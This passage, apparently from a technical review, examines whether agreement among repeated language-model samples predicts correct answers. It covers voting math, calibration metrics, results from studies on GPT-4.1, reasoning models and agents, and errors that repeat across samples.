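| 25 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 45 | 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
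| None of the three | 0 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

The variance is the same in every row because it depends only on how the samples differ from one another, so all the difference in error comes from bias. A high value of A therefore means low variance, but we can't infer the bias from it without knowing something else about the errors.

Dividing both sides of the identity by two turns the left side into the ordinary error rate, 1 − p. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (Kohavi and Wolpert, 1996) decomposes the misclassification rate in a way that avoids the negative variances of some earlier decompositions. Researchers traditionally calculate bias and variance across repeated training runs, but *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) calculates them across repeated answers from one fixed model.

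*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) found that squared bias and variance were approximately equal for each image that large classifiers labelled correctly. By the identity above, A would equal p if squared bias and variance were equal. With one-hot answers, this can't happen when p is between 0.5 and 1, because A is then below p. For example, at p = 0.9 with one wrong alternative, squared bias is 0.02 and variance is 0.18. The paper's result doesn't contradict this, because the classifiers gave a probability for every label instead of a single answer, but it also doesn't justify reading A as the accuracy on a question.

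### Where the vote settles

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the modal answer eventually wins, whether or not it is correct. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves this using the margin δ, the gap in probability between the modal answer and the runner-up. The vote can miss the modal answer only if some rival gets at least as many votes. For any one rival, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this in n samples to $e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With k rivals, the total chance is at most $ke^{-n\delta^2/2}$, which still shrinks to zero as n grows.

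Consider two questions on which a model is right 40% of the time. On the first, it spreads its errors over six wrong answers with a probability of 0.1 each, so A is 0.16 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.22. On the second, it always makes the same mistake, so A is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If ties are broken at random, the chance that the vote is right is:

| Samples | Errors spread over six answers (A = 0.22) | One repeated error (A = 0.52) |
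|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 41 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 101 | >0.99 | 0.02 |

The samples agree more on the second question, where voting lowers accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) uses the word "backfire" for such cases.

Khanbayov and Kurban write that "Aggregation removes variance, never bias". This could mislead if bias means squared bias, which is 0.42 on the first question even though the vote becomes almost certain to be right. The correct answer only needs more votes than any other single answer, so the vote can be right despite a fairly large squared bias when the errors are scattered.

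Some models of voting leave this out by treating all wrong answers as one. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) uses such a two-outcome model in its main analysis. In this model, the vote on each question converges to right if p is above 0.5 and to wrong if it is below. Convergence is slow near 0.5, so a benchmark with a mix of questions can show a smooth rise in accuracy even though no single question behaves that way. This explanation of the smooth curve is useful, but the 0.5 threshold is too strict when there are many possible answers. In the Llama data that Bay and Yearick analysed, p was above 0.5 on only 20% of problems, yet the vote levelled off at 45% correct.

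Wrong-answer collision affects the final vote mainly when p is above 0 but below 0.5. Above 0.5, the correct answer wins no matter how the errors are distributed, and at 0 it can't win. Althoubi uses the term "danger zone" for all questions with fewer than half their samples correct, including those with none correct.

Bay and Yearick suggest that the vote needs on the order of 1/A samples to settle, and they call 1/A the effective number of answers. It is about 4.5 for the first question in the table and 1.9 for the second. This is a rough guide at best, because the margin between the top two answers matters more. If a model splits 51/49 between two answers, 1/A is almost exactly 2, but after 101 samples the more likely answer still wins only about 58% of the time.

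### How the mix of questions changes the correlation

A benchmark can show any correlation between agreement and accuracy, from perfectly positive to perfectly negative, depending on which questions it contains. Imagine a simulated benchmark with three kinds of question:

- On easy questions, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and one wrong answer with probability 0.1, so A is 0.82.
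- On trap questions, these probabilities are reversed, so A is again 0.82 but p is 0.1.
- On scattered questions, p is 0.4 and six wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, so A is 0.22.

Here are four versions of the benchmark, each with 100 questions:

| Easy | Trap | Scattered | Average A | Average p | Vote right with many samples | Correlation between A and p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
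| 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 100% | +1 |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 90% | +0.56 |
| 15 | 25 | 60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 75% | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 60% | −1 |

Average agreement is the same in all four cases, although average accuracy more than halves. The correlation is positive as long as the average p of the high-agreement questions is above that of the scattered questions, which is 0.4. Traps lower the high-agreement average, which is exactly 0.4 with 15 easy questions to 25 traps. These correlations use the true probabilities. With ten samples per question, random error would usually bring the positive and negative correlations closer to zero.

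The link also depends on whether correctness is measured for single samples or for the vote. In the second version, A has a correlation of +0.56 with p, but the vote is wrong only on the ten traps, all of which have high agreement. When agreement is high, a single sample is therefore more likely to be correct, but the vote is less likely to be. A more realistic benchmark would also include questions on which the model is close to guessing and its most common answer is wrong. These have low agreement and low accuracy, so with enough of them, high agreement would make the vote more likely to be correct too.

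Khanbayov and Kurban use the plurality share as the confidence score for the modal answer. If the share is unrelated to whether that answer is right, its AUROC is only 0.5. They also prove that agreement can be close to 1 on sets of questions where the vote is almost always wrong.

### Comparing models and comparing questions

Suppose that three models answer the same set of two-option questions. The first gives its preferred answer 60% of the time on every question, the second 80% and the third 95%. Their preferred answers are correct on 60%, 80% and 95% of the questions respectively. The first model's average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, because it also gets some answers right when it departs from a wrong preference. Its A is 0.52 on every question. The corresponding figures are 0.68 for the second model and 0.905 for the third:

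| Model | Average A | Average p | Range of A across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.52 | none |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.68 | none |
| Third | 0.905 | 0.905 | none |

Agreement predicts accuracy perfectly across the models, so a user could choose the best model by its agreement. But each model's agreement is the same on every question, so the user couldn't use it to decide which of that model's answers to check.

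The averages match because the models are calibrated. If answers that a model gives with probability q are correct a fraction q of the time, each possible answer contributes q × q to the average accuracy, and the sum of these squares is A. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved this result for classifiers whose randomness comes from training in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021). They also trained pairs of image classifiers with the same settings but different random starting points, data orders or training data. The share of test images on which a pair disagreed was close to the error rate. When both classifiers had the same training data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

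The same algebra applies to repeated samples from a language model, but only if the model's answer distribution is calibrated. Jiang and colleagues did not prove why calibration held for their classifiers, so we can't assume it holds elsewhere. Testing it requires an answer key.

Agreement and accuracy may be uncorrelated across questions even when their averages are equal. In a set of 9 easy, 15 trap and 56 scattered questions from the simulated benchmark, agreement (A) and accuracy (p) both average 0.40, but the correlation between them is zero. High-agreement and low-agreement questions each have an average accuracy of 0.4.

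Part of the correlation between agreement and accuracy across models also follows from the formula. Average A must be at least the square of average p, so it is at least 0.25 for a model with 50% accuracy and at least 0.90 for one with 95% accuracy. A similar problem arises when comparing the answers of different models, because two accurate models often agree by both being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracies before judging how similar their errors are. Without such an adjustment, A may be higher for one model than for another only because the first answers more questions correctly.

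Agreement can also correlate with accuracy across questions but not across models. On the radiation exam, Llama-2 was unanimous slightly more often than GPT-4 but had far lower accuracy. This doesn't show whether each model's unanimous answers were more accurate than its other answers. Pooling several models' answers before calculating a correlation mixes differences between models with differences between questions. Researchers need to calculate the correlation across questions separately for each model to find out whether agreement can identify that model's errors.

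## How well agreement predicts correct answers

Mathematically, almost any correlation between agreement and accuracy is possible, so only tests against an answer key can show how well agreement predicts accuracy in practice. Published results range from barely better than guessing to quite good, partly because the tests measure different things.

### Four tests of a confidence score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions many times each, and its plurality share on each question serves as the confidence score for its modal answer. These are invented results:

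| Plurality share | Questions | Modal answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| 0.6 | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| 0.4 | 20 | 6 (30%) |

Researchers commonly apply four tests to such data:

- Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) compares the order of the questions by score with their order by correctness. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.31 here.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each group of questions weighted by its size. Here it is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15.
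- AUROC, the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, is 0.67 if ties count as half.
- A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate as a system accepts more answers, starting with the highest scores. Here the error rate is 30% for the first 50 answers, 37.5% for the first 80 and 44% for all 100.

Subtracting 0.15 from every score would cut the ECE to 0.05 and leave the other three results unchanged, since they depend only on the order of the scores. So a badly calibrated score can still be good for picking out likely errors. Conversely, giving every answer a score of 0.56 would produce an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

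Rank correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome look weaker than they are. If no two questions have the same score and a fraction M of the answers are right, then

$$\rho = (2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{3M(1-M)}$$

Even a perfect ranking gives a ρ of at most 0.87. When half the answers are right, a ρ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62. When a third are right, a ρ of 0.59 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. Tied scores make the AUROC somewhat lower for the same ρ.

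### Which answer to grade

Systems that vote return the modal answer, so Ding treats the correctness of that answer as the main target and the share of correct samples as a secondary one. Agreement can correlate quite differently with the two. For the small model GPT-4.1 nano on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, agreement had a ρ of 0.21 with the correctness of the modal answer. Its ρ with the share of correct samples was 0.12, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, agreement correlated more strongly with the share of correct samples (0.54) than with the correctness of the modal answer (0.38).

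Part of the link between agreement and the share of correct samples is automatic. The share of correct samples equals the share that gave the most common answer if that answer is right, and can't exceed the remaining share if it is wrong.

Some researchers grade one particular answer instead. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) grades the greedy answer and draws 20 more samples at temperature 1 to measure disagreement. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) grades one sampled answer, whose agreement score is the share of 100 other samples that match it. Unlike A or the plurality share, this score can differ between two sampled answers to the same question.

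*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) explains that when AUROC is calculated over answers to different questions, a score can do well just by being lower on hard questions. Only the AUROC within a question predicts whether weighting votes by confidence will beat a plain vote. But a score that falls on hard questions is useful to someone deciding which questions to check. The AUROCs below all compare answers to different questions.

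### Confident errors in GPT-4.1

Ding's July 2026 audit used 265,000 samples from an assignment in a graduate computer science course. Each of 53 students compared two conditions on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano against GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without step-by-step reasoning, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They sampled every question 50 times at temperature 1. Half of the entries (one student's results for one question under one condition) came from GPQA Diamond and half from AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

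Agreement correlated positively with the correctness of the modal answer in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with ρ between 0.20 and 0.59. In the GPQA results below, "high agreement" means that at least 80% of the samples gave the modal answer (an A of at least 0.64). The error rates at lower agreement are derived from the other published rates.

| | Modal answer right | ρ | Entries with high agreement | Wrong at high agreement | Wrong at lower agreement | ECE |
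|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 40% | 0.21 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.36 |
| Mini (paired with nano) | 51% | 0.30 | 67% | 43% | 61% | 0.33 |
| Mini (paired with step-by-step) | 52% | 0.26 | 59% | 39% | 61% | 0.30 |
| Mini, step-by-step | 58% | 0.38 | 59% | 28% | 62% | 0.22 |
| Mini (paired with GPT-4.1) | 52% | 0.35 | 62% | 36% | 68% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.20 | 77% | 48% | 65% | 0.41 |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, with an average plurality share of 0.89, but it was no more accurate than mini. Accepting only its high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate from 52% to 48% while discarding nearly a quarter of the answers. The same rule applied to mini with step-by-step reasoning would have lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%. Agreement therefore helped predict correct answers for both models, but much less for GPT-4.1.

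GPT-4.1's ECE of 0.41 equals the gap between its average plurality share and its accuracy. Lowering every score by a fixed amount would remove much of this error, but it wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

Correlations were higher on AIME than on GPQA, at 0.47 to 0.59 for nano and mini and 0.31 for GPT-4.1. This fits the idea that agreement is better evidence of correctness when there are many possible wrong answers. But AIME also differs from GPQA in subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of possible answers.

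The audit has several weaknesses. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. Ding also chose the comparison between GPT-4.1 and mini after seeing earlier analyses. To check it, he ran both models again on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions and a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average plurality share (0.89 against 0.82), and both were right on 48% of the questions. Its ρ was again lower (0.35 against 0.41), but with so few questions, a difference that small could easily be chance.

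The main study includes no models trained to reason at length, and GPT-4.1 is several generations old. An exploratory check on three Claude models, which do reason internally, found a similar pattern, in which the most self-consistent model was not the most accurate. The answer key may also be wrong for some GPQA questions, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are.

### Repeated answers on a nursing examination

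Agreement did considerably better on a professional examination. Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, put 237 multiple-choice questions to four systems twice each. They report correct repeated answers as a share of all 237 questions. Dividing by the number of repeated answers instead shows how far a user could have trusted them:

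| | Same answer twice | Right among repeated answers | Right among changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 206 (87%) | 192 (93%) | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 202 (85%) | 187 (93%) | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 166 (70%) | 142 (86%) | 30% |
| Sider Fusion | 169 (71%) | 126 (75%) | 38% |

The last column is the average over the two attempts. Keeping only the repeated answers would have cut GPT-4o's error rate from 31% to 14% and DeepSeek's from 13% to 7%. GPT-4o and Sider Fusion, a browser tool that picks among several companies' models, repeated about the same number of answers, but 86% of GPT-4o's repeated answers were correct, compared with 75% of Sider Fusion's.

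The two attempts used different prompts. In the first, the systems had to give the correct option, and in the second they had to explain every option before choosing. The figures therefore reflect both sampling variation and sensitivity to the prompt, and an answer that stays the same across different prompts may be more trustworthy than one that only recurs under an identical prompt. Still, even one repetition was a better guide to correctness than the systems' own confidence ratings. In the second attempt, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 165 of its 166 right answers, but also on 67 of its 71 wrong ones.

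### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Other tests are less favourable to agreement. Ding compared it with stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Stated confidence was the model's own rating from 0 to 100, averaged over ten requests. P(True) was the probability that the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether its modal answer was correct. The rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but with only 50 questions the margins of error were far wider than these gaps. Stated confidence had the best risk–coverage curve, although the software could extract a rating for only 39 of the questions, and these were easier than average. Averaging the ranks from all three scores gave an ECE of 0.13, compared with 0.30 for agreement alone.

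Mbacke and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the same family of models. For agreement they used three scores based on the meanings of the samples, and they report whichever did best on each dataset, which slightly favours agreement. These are the AUROCs, with the range across GPT-4.1, mini and nano:

| Questions | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.73–0.79 | 0.63–0.64 |
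| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.71–0.75 | 0.70–0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 0.65–0.69 | 0.63–0.74 |
| SciQ (science, four options) | 0.65–0.72 | 0.77–0.90 |

Agreement predicted correct answers clearly better than stated confidence did on SimpleQA, the OpenAI question set on which accuracy had earlier risen with answer frequency. Stated confidence was better in five of the six comparisons on multiple-choice questions. On both multiple-choice sets, agreement became less informative as the models got larger, while stated confidence became more informative. On SciQ, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.72 for nano to 0.65 for GPT-4.1, while the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Ding similarly found that the largest model's agreement was the least informative on GPQA.

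Combining several kinds of evidence gave the best results. Mbacke and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the agreement scores and on how often the model had been right on similar questions. The classifier had the highest AUROC in 11 of their 12 comparisons for the GPT-4.1 family. But it needs an answer key for those earlier questions, and agreement is appealing largely because measuring it doesn't require one.

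### Reasoning models

In 2026, two groups tested agreement on open models trained to write long reasoning chains. They reached different conclusions about whether agreement predicts correct answers better than the models' stated confidence.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine models with up to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 families, on two sets of mathematics problems and three of general questions. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, agreement across 100 samples predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.09. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 and an ECE of 0.27, even with the best of ten prompts for eliciting it. Agreement was well calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.04) but less so on the general questions (0.14).

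They also show why more samples can't fix all of the remaining error. If C is the reported confidence, S the true probability that another sample matches the answer, and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C| \le |\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C| + |\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]|$$

The left side is the calibration error at that confidence level. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term on the right, which is the error in estimating agreement. It doesn't change the second term, the gap between agreement and accuracy, which grows when the model repeats the same mistake across samples.

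The same paper trained a model to predict agreement, using only two samples per question and no answer key. Users of this predictor need to draw just one answer. Its ECE was 0.08, about as good as drawing 100 samples, but its AUROC was only 0.69. It predicted average accuracy well at each level of confidence but was much worse at telling which answers were wrong.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, used fewer samples and found that stated confidence was slightly better. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

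| | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 70.6 | 79.4 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 84.2 |
| Other sciences | 66.6 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Humanities | 63.3 | 71.3 | 68.5 | 72.6 | 74.9 |

With two samples, the plurality share can only be 0.5 or 1, so many right and wrong answers tie. Eight samples allow finer distinctions and 100 finer still, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the studies. The models and questions also differed, and Del and colleagues graded the most common answer rather than one sample.

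Results varied by benchmark. On AIME, agreement across eight samples had an AUROC of 90.0, against 81.7 for stated confidence, although that lead is uncertain with only 60 problems. Agreement was also the better predictor on law questions, where both did poorly (66.8 against 59.4). On GPQA Diamond, its AUROC was 75.4. By the formula above, Ding's correlations on that benchmark correspond to AUROCs of at most about 62 for GPT-4.1 and 72 for mini with step-by-step reasoning. Agreement therefore seems somewhat more informative for these reasoning models than for GPT-4.1, but not much more so than for an ordinary model that writes out its working.

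Using both signals on two samples beat using either one alone on eight in all three subject areas. The signals were least correlated when there were few samples, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's run may end in an edited file or a refund instead of a short answer, so researchers often record only whether it succeeded. Outcome consistency, the (2p − 1)² score of Rabanser and colleagues, uses such records, with p the agent's success rate on a task. It equals the agreement between the outcomes of two runs, p² + (1 − p)², corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, with a chance agreement of 0.5. With five runs per task, it can take only three values:

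| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every run scores 1, even if it fails in a different way each time. The score is also slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task should score 0, but its score from five runs would average 0.2.

Counting repeated success avoids giving an agent credit for failing consistently. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The agent succeeded every time on only about 36% of tasks and at least once on about 78%, so it must have failed every time on about 22%. Outcome consistency would give a full score on about 58% of tasks, made up of the 36% that the agent always completed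 and the 22% that it never completed.

Some of this inconsistency came from unclear task instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Disagreement between runs can therefore reflect an ambiguous request as well as the agent's uncertainty about how to carry it out.

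#### Comparing agents with each other

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times per task. The tasks were GAIA's research tasks for general assistants and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low to modest for every model and had not reliably improved in the newest ones, although accuracy had risen substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

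The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that when each run either passes or fails, agreement between runs falls as accuracy rises towards 0.5. A weak model that fails most tasks every time can therefore be more consistent than a better one that solves them half the time.

In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) found that two coding agents with nearly the same success rate had very different scores for behavioral consistency across tasks. GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks and scored 0.81, while an agent built on Llama-405B solved 26% and scored 0.07. The evidence is thin, because GPT-4o had only 116 runs and the Llama agents ran in different software. The score is also indirect, because it compares which features of a run (such as its length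 or number of errors) a statistical model used to predict success. When they compared the features directly, the large gap between the agents disappeared.

#### Comparing tasks for one agent

None of those comparisons shows whether an agent is right more often on the tasks it handles consistently. Yagubyan's office agents were right more often when their tool use was consistent, but his figures pool six models, so a model that was both more consistent and more accurate than the rest could produce the same pattern.

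Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, analysed each model separately. Four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions by searching for and retrieving documents, with ten runs per question at temperature 0.7. He called a question consistent if the runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and inconsistent if they followed four or more:

| | Right on consistent questions | Right on inconsistent questions | Best AUROC for detecting errors |
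|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

The gap is large for all four models, but much of it reflects question difficulty. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average success and controlled for it. The association between agreement and accuracy remained substantial for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and vanished for Claude. This control may be too strict, since each model's own success is part of the difficulty estimate. Even if agreement mostly reflects difficulty, it can still be useful to someone who doesn't know how hard a question is.

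Consistency was a poor sign of correctness on the hardest questions. Models behaved consistently on these questions in 61 cases, but the scoring software marked the answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 answers were correct but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 real errors.

Agreement also predicted correct answers better than stated confidence did here. On 100 questions with five runs each, agreement had an AUROC of 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama, while stated confidence was close to guessing, at 0.48 to 0.55. Combining the two was no better than using agreement alone, unlike in the tests by Del and colleagues. The agents rated their confidence in a separate request after each run, which may have made the ratings less informative.

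What the runs agree on can matter as much as how often they agree. When three runs of GPT-5, Claude or Llama all gave the same answer, that answer was right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for single runs. Gemini's unanimous answers were right 73.4% of the time, barely above the 72.2% for its single runs, even though the number of action sequences was a better indicator of errors for Gemini than for any other model.

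### Where the errors fall

High agreement is useful when few of a model's errors occur there. If agreement were uninformative, a group of questions would contain the same share of the errors as of the questions. The published rates allow this comparison for several of the models above:

| | High agreement means | Share of questions | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 80% of 50 samples match | 77% | 71% |
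| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step, GPQA | 80% of 50 samples match | 59% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | at most two action sequences in ten runs | 78% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, HotpotQA | at most two action sequences in ten runs | 61% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3, nursing | same answer twice | 87% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, nursing | same answer twice | 70% | 33% |

Ding concludes that agreement best predicts correct answers when it is unsaturated, meaning that a model's agreement scores are not bunched near the top. His comparison of GPT-4.1 with mini fits this conclusion. On the nursing examination, however, DeepSeek repeated 87% of its answers, and those answers were still far more accurate than the ones it changed. Saturation seems to weaken the prediction mainly when a model is also often wrong, because many of its errors must then have high agreement.

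Agreement was also more informative on short factual questions and competition mathematics than on most multiple-choice questions, as expected if varied wrong answers rarely match. The nursing examination was an exception, perhaps because the models knew most of the material and the two prompts differed. Agreement among eight samples ranked answers better than agreement between two. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step probably also helped, though the improvement was only borderline significant.

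All of these results come from comparing questions for a single model. Agreement was much less reliable for comparing models. On GPQA, it would have ranked GPT-4.1 above mini, even though mini was at least as accurate and its high-agreement answers were wrong less often.

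## Wrong answers that repeat across samples

Nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong. In the extreme case, called a *self-consistent error*, a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample.

### How common these errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare a model's greedy answer, when it is wrong, with 15 samples drawn at temperature 0.5. They call the error self-consistent if all 15 samples are equivalent to the greedy answer, and inconsistent if any sample differs.

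Because the low temperature makes matches more likely, some errors that are self-consistent by this definition would vary at a higher temperature.

Tan and colleagues compared models of nine sizes. Inconsistent errors became rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed level or became more common. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) had found a similar pattern across 26 models in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*. They turned each answer into 20 multiple-choice questions, with the answer among the options, and counted how often the model chose it again. Larger models chose their wrong answers again more often. This test measures whether a model repeats an answer when the question format changes, not whether it does so under an identical prompt.

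Suppose a smaller model gets 40% of questions wrong and a larger one gets 20% wrong, and both make self-consistent errors on 10% of questions. Checking for agreement across samples would miss 25% of the smaller model's errors and 50% of the larger model's. The larger model's unanimous answers may still be more trustworthy, because more of its right answers are unanimous too.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures how often small open models are unanimously wrong about financial documents, using eight resamples per question at temperature 0.7. The last two columns follow from its published rates for the FinQA question set:

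| | Accuracy | Unanimous | Unanimous and wrong | Wrong among unanimous answers | Unanimous among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 19% | 23% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 5% | 14% | 13% |

Qwen was more accurate than Llama, but most of Qwen's errors were unanimous, while few of Llama's were because its answers varied so much. The two models come from different families, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of size or accuracy alone. On TAT-QA, an easier set, between 4% and 7% of answers were unanimous and wrong.

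### Why agreement misses them

Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a score that groups samples by meaning, on inconsistent and self-consistent errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

Part of this failure follows from the definition. Suppose that every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and that a fraction *u* of the right answers does too. A random error and a random right answer then tie with probability *u*, and a tie counts as half. Otherwise the right answer has the higher entropy and looks less certain than the error. So

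$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{u}{2}$$

The result can't exceed 0.5, however well the method groups answers, and we would expect 0.46 if 92% of the right answers had zero entropy. The actual figures may differ a little, because the researchers calculated entropy from ten samples but selected the errors using 15. This selection also inflates the 0.88, because every inconsistent error has at least one sample that differs from the greedy answer.

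Checking whether samples agree can miss errors that repeat across them, but this doesn't show that repeated errors are harder to detect by other means. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two issues. They drew three samples per question from four small models on three sets of factual questions. When no sample was right, they called the error repeated if at least two samples matched and varied if none did.

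Disagreement among the answers detected errors that varied across samples better than errors that repeated, with an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 higher. The researchers then measured differences in wording or meaning between whole responses instead, which they had not used to classify the errors. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

These measures used the same three samples to classify the errors and to score them. For one model, LLaDA, the researchers also drew 18 samples for each of 50 questions per dataset, and used half to classify the errors and the other half to score them. The gap was about 0.3 on TriviaQA but only 0.07 for wording and 0.02 for meaning on PopQA, so some of the original gap came from using the same samples twice.

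Another test did not compare samples. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill in the tokens over many steps. Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on when each answer token was settled and the model's confidence at that point. The classifier detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 and varied errors with 0.64 to 0.89. Repeated errors were harder to detect in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in four. They therefore seem somewhat harder to detect even without using agreement, but the gap is much smaller than the contrast between 0.46 and 0.88 suggests.

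### Unanimous answers on a law school exam

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, argues that strong reasoning models repeat nearly all their errors across samples, so majority voting would correct few of them. Ku gave eight models the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and drew five samples per question. Six were leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two were small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

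The official April 2025 test has 77 questions and is more recent than the models' training data. Each leading model gave the same answer in all five samples on 92% to 97% of the questions, while the small models did so on 22% and 38%. Voting across the samples raised each small model's score by three questions and each leading model's by at most two. Ku concludes that the leading models' errors are deterministic, with the same wrong answer in all five samples.

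The published counts only partly support this. Even on the official test, the six leading models made 17 errors between them in their first samples, and voting corrected five. Ku also used 1,037 older questions, which give a clearer picture. The error counts here follow from the published accuracies:

| | Unanimous | Errors in first sample | Corrected by voting | Right answers lost by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
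| GPT-5 | 93% | 28 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 92% | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 93% | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 89% | 57 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 35% | 428 | 98 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 45% | 374 | 99 | 48 |

Voting corrected 40% of the leading models' errors but only 25% of the small models' errors. The small models still gained more accuracy (3.9 and 4.9 percentage points, against at most 1.7) because they had far more errors to correct.

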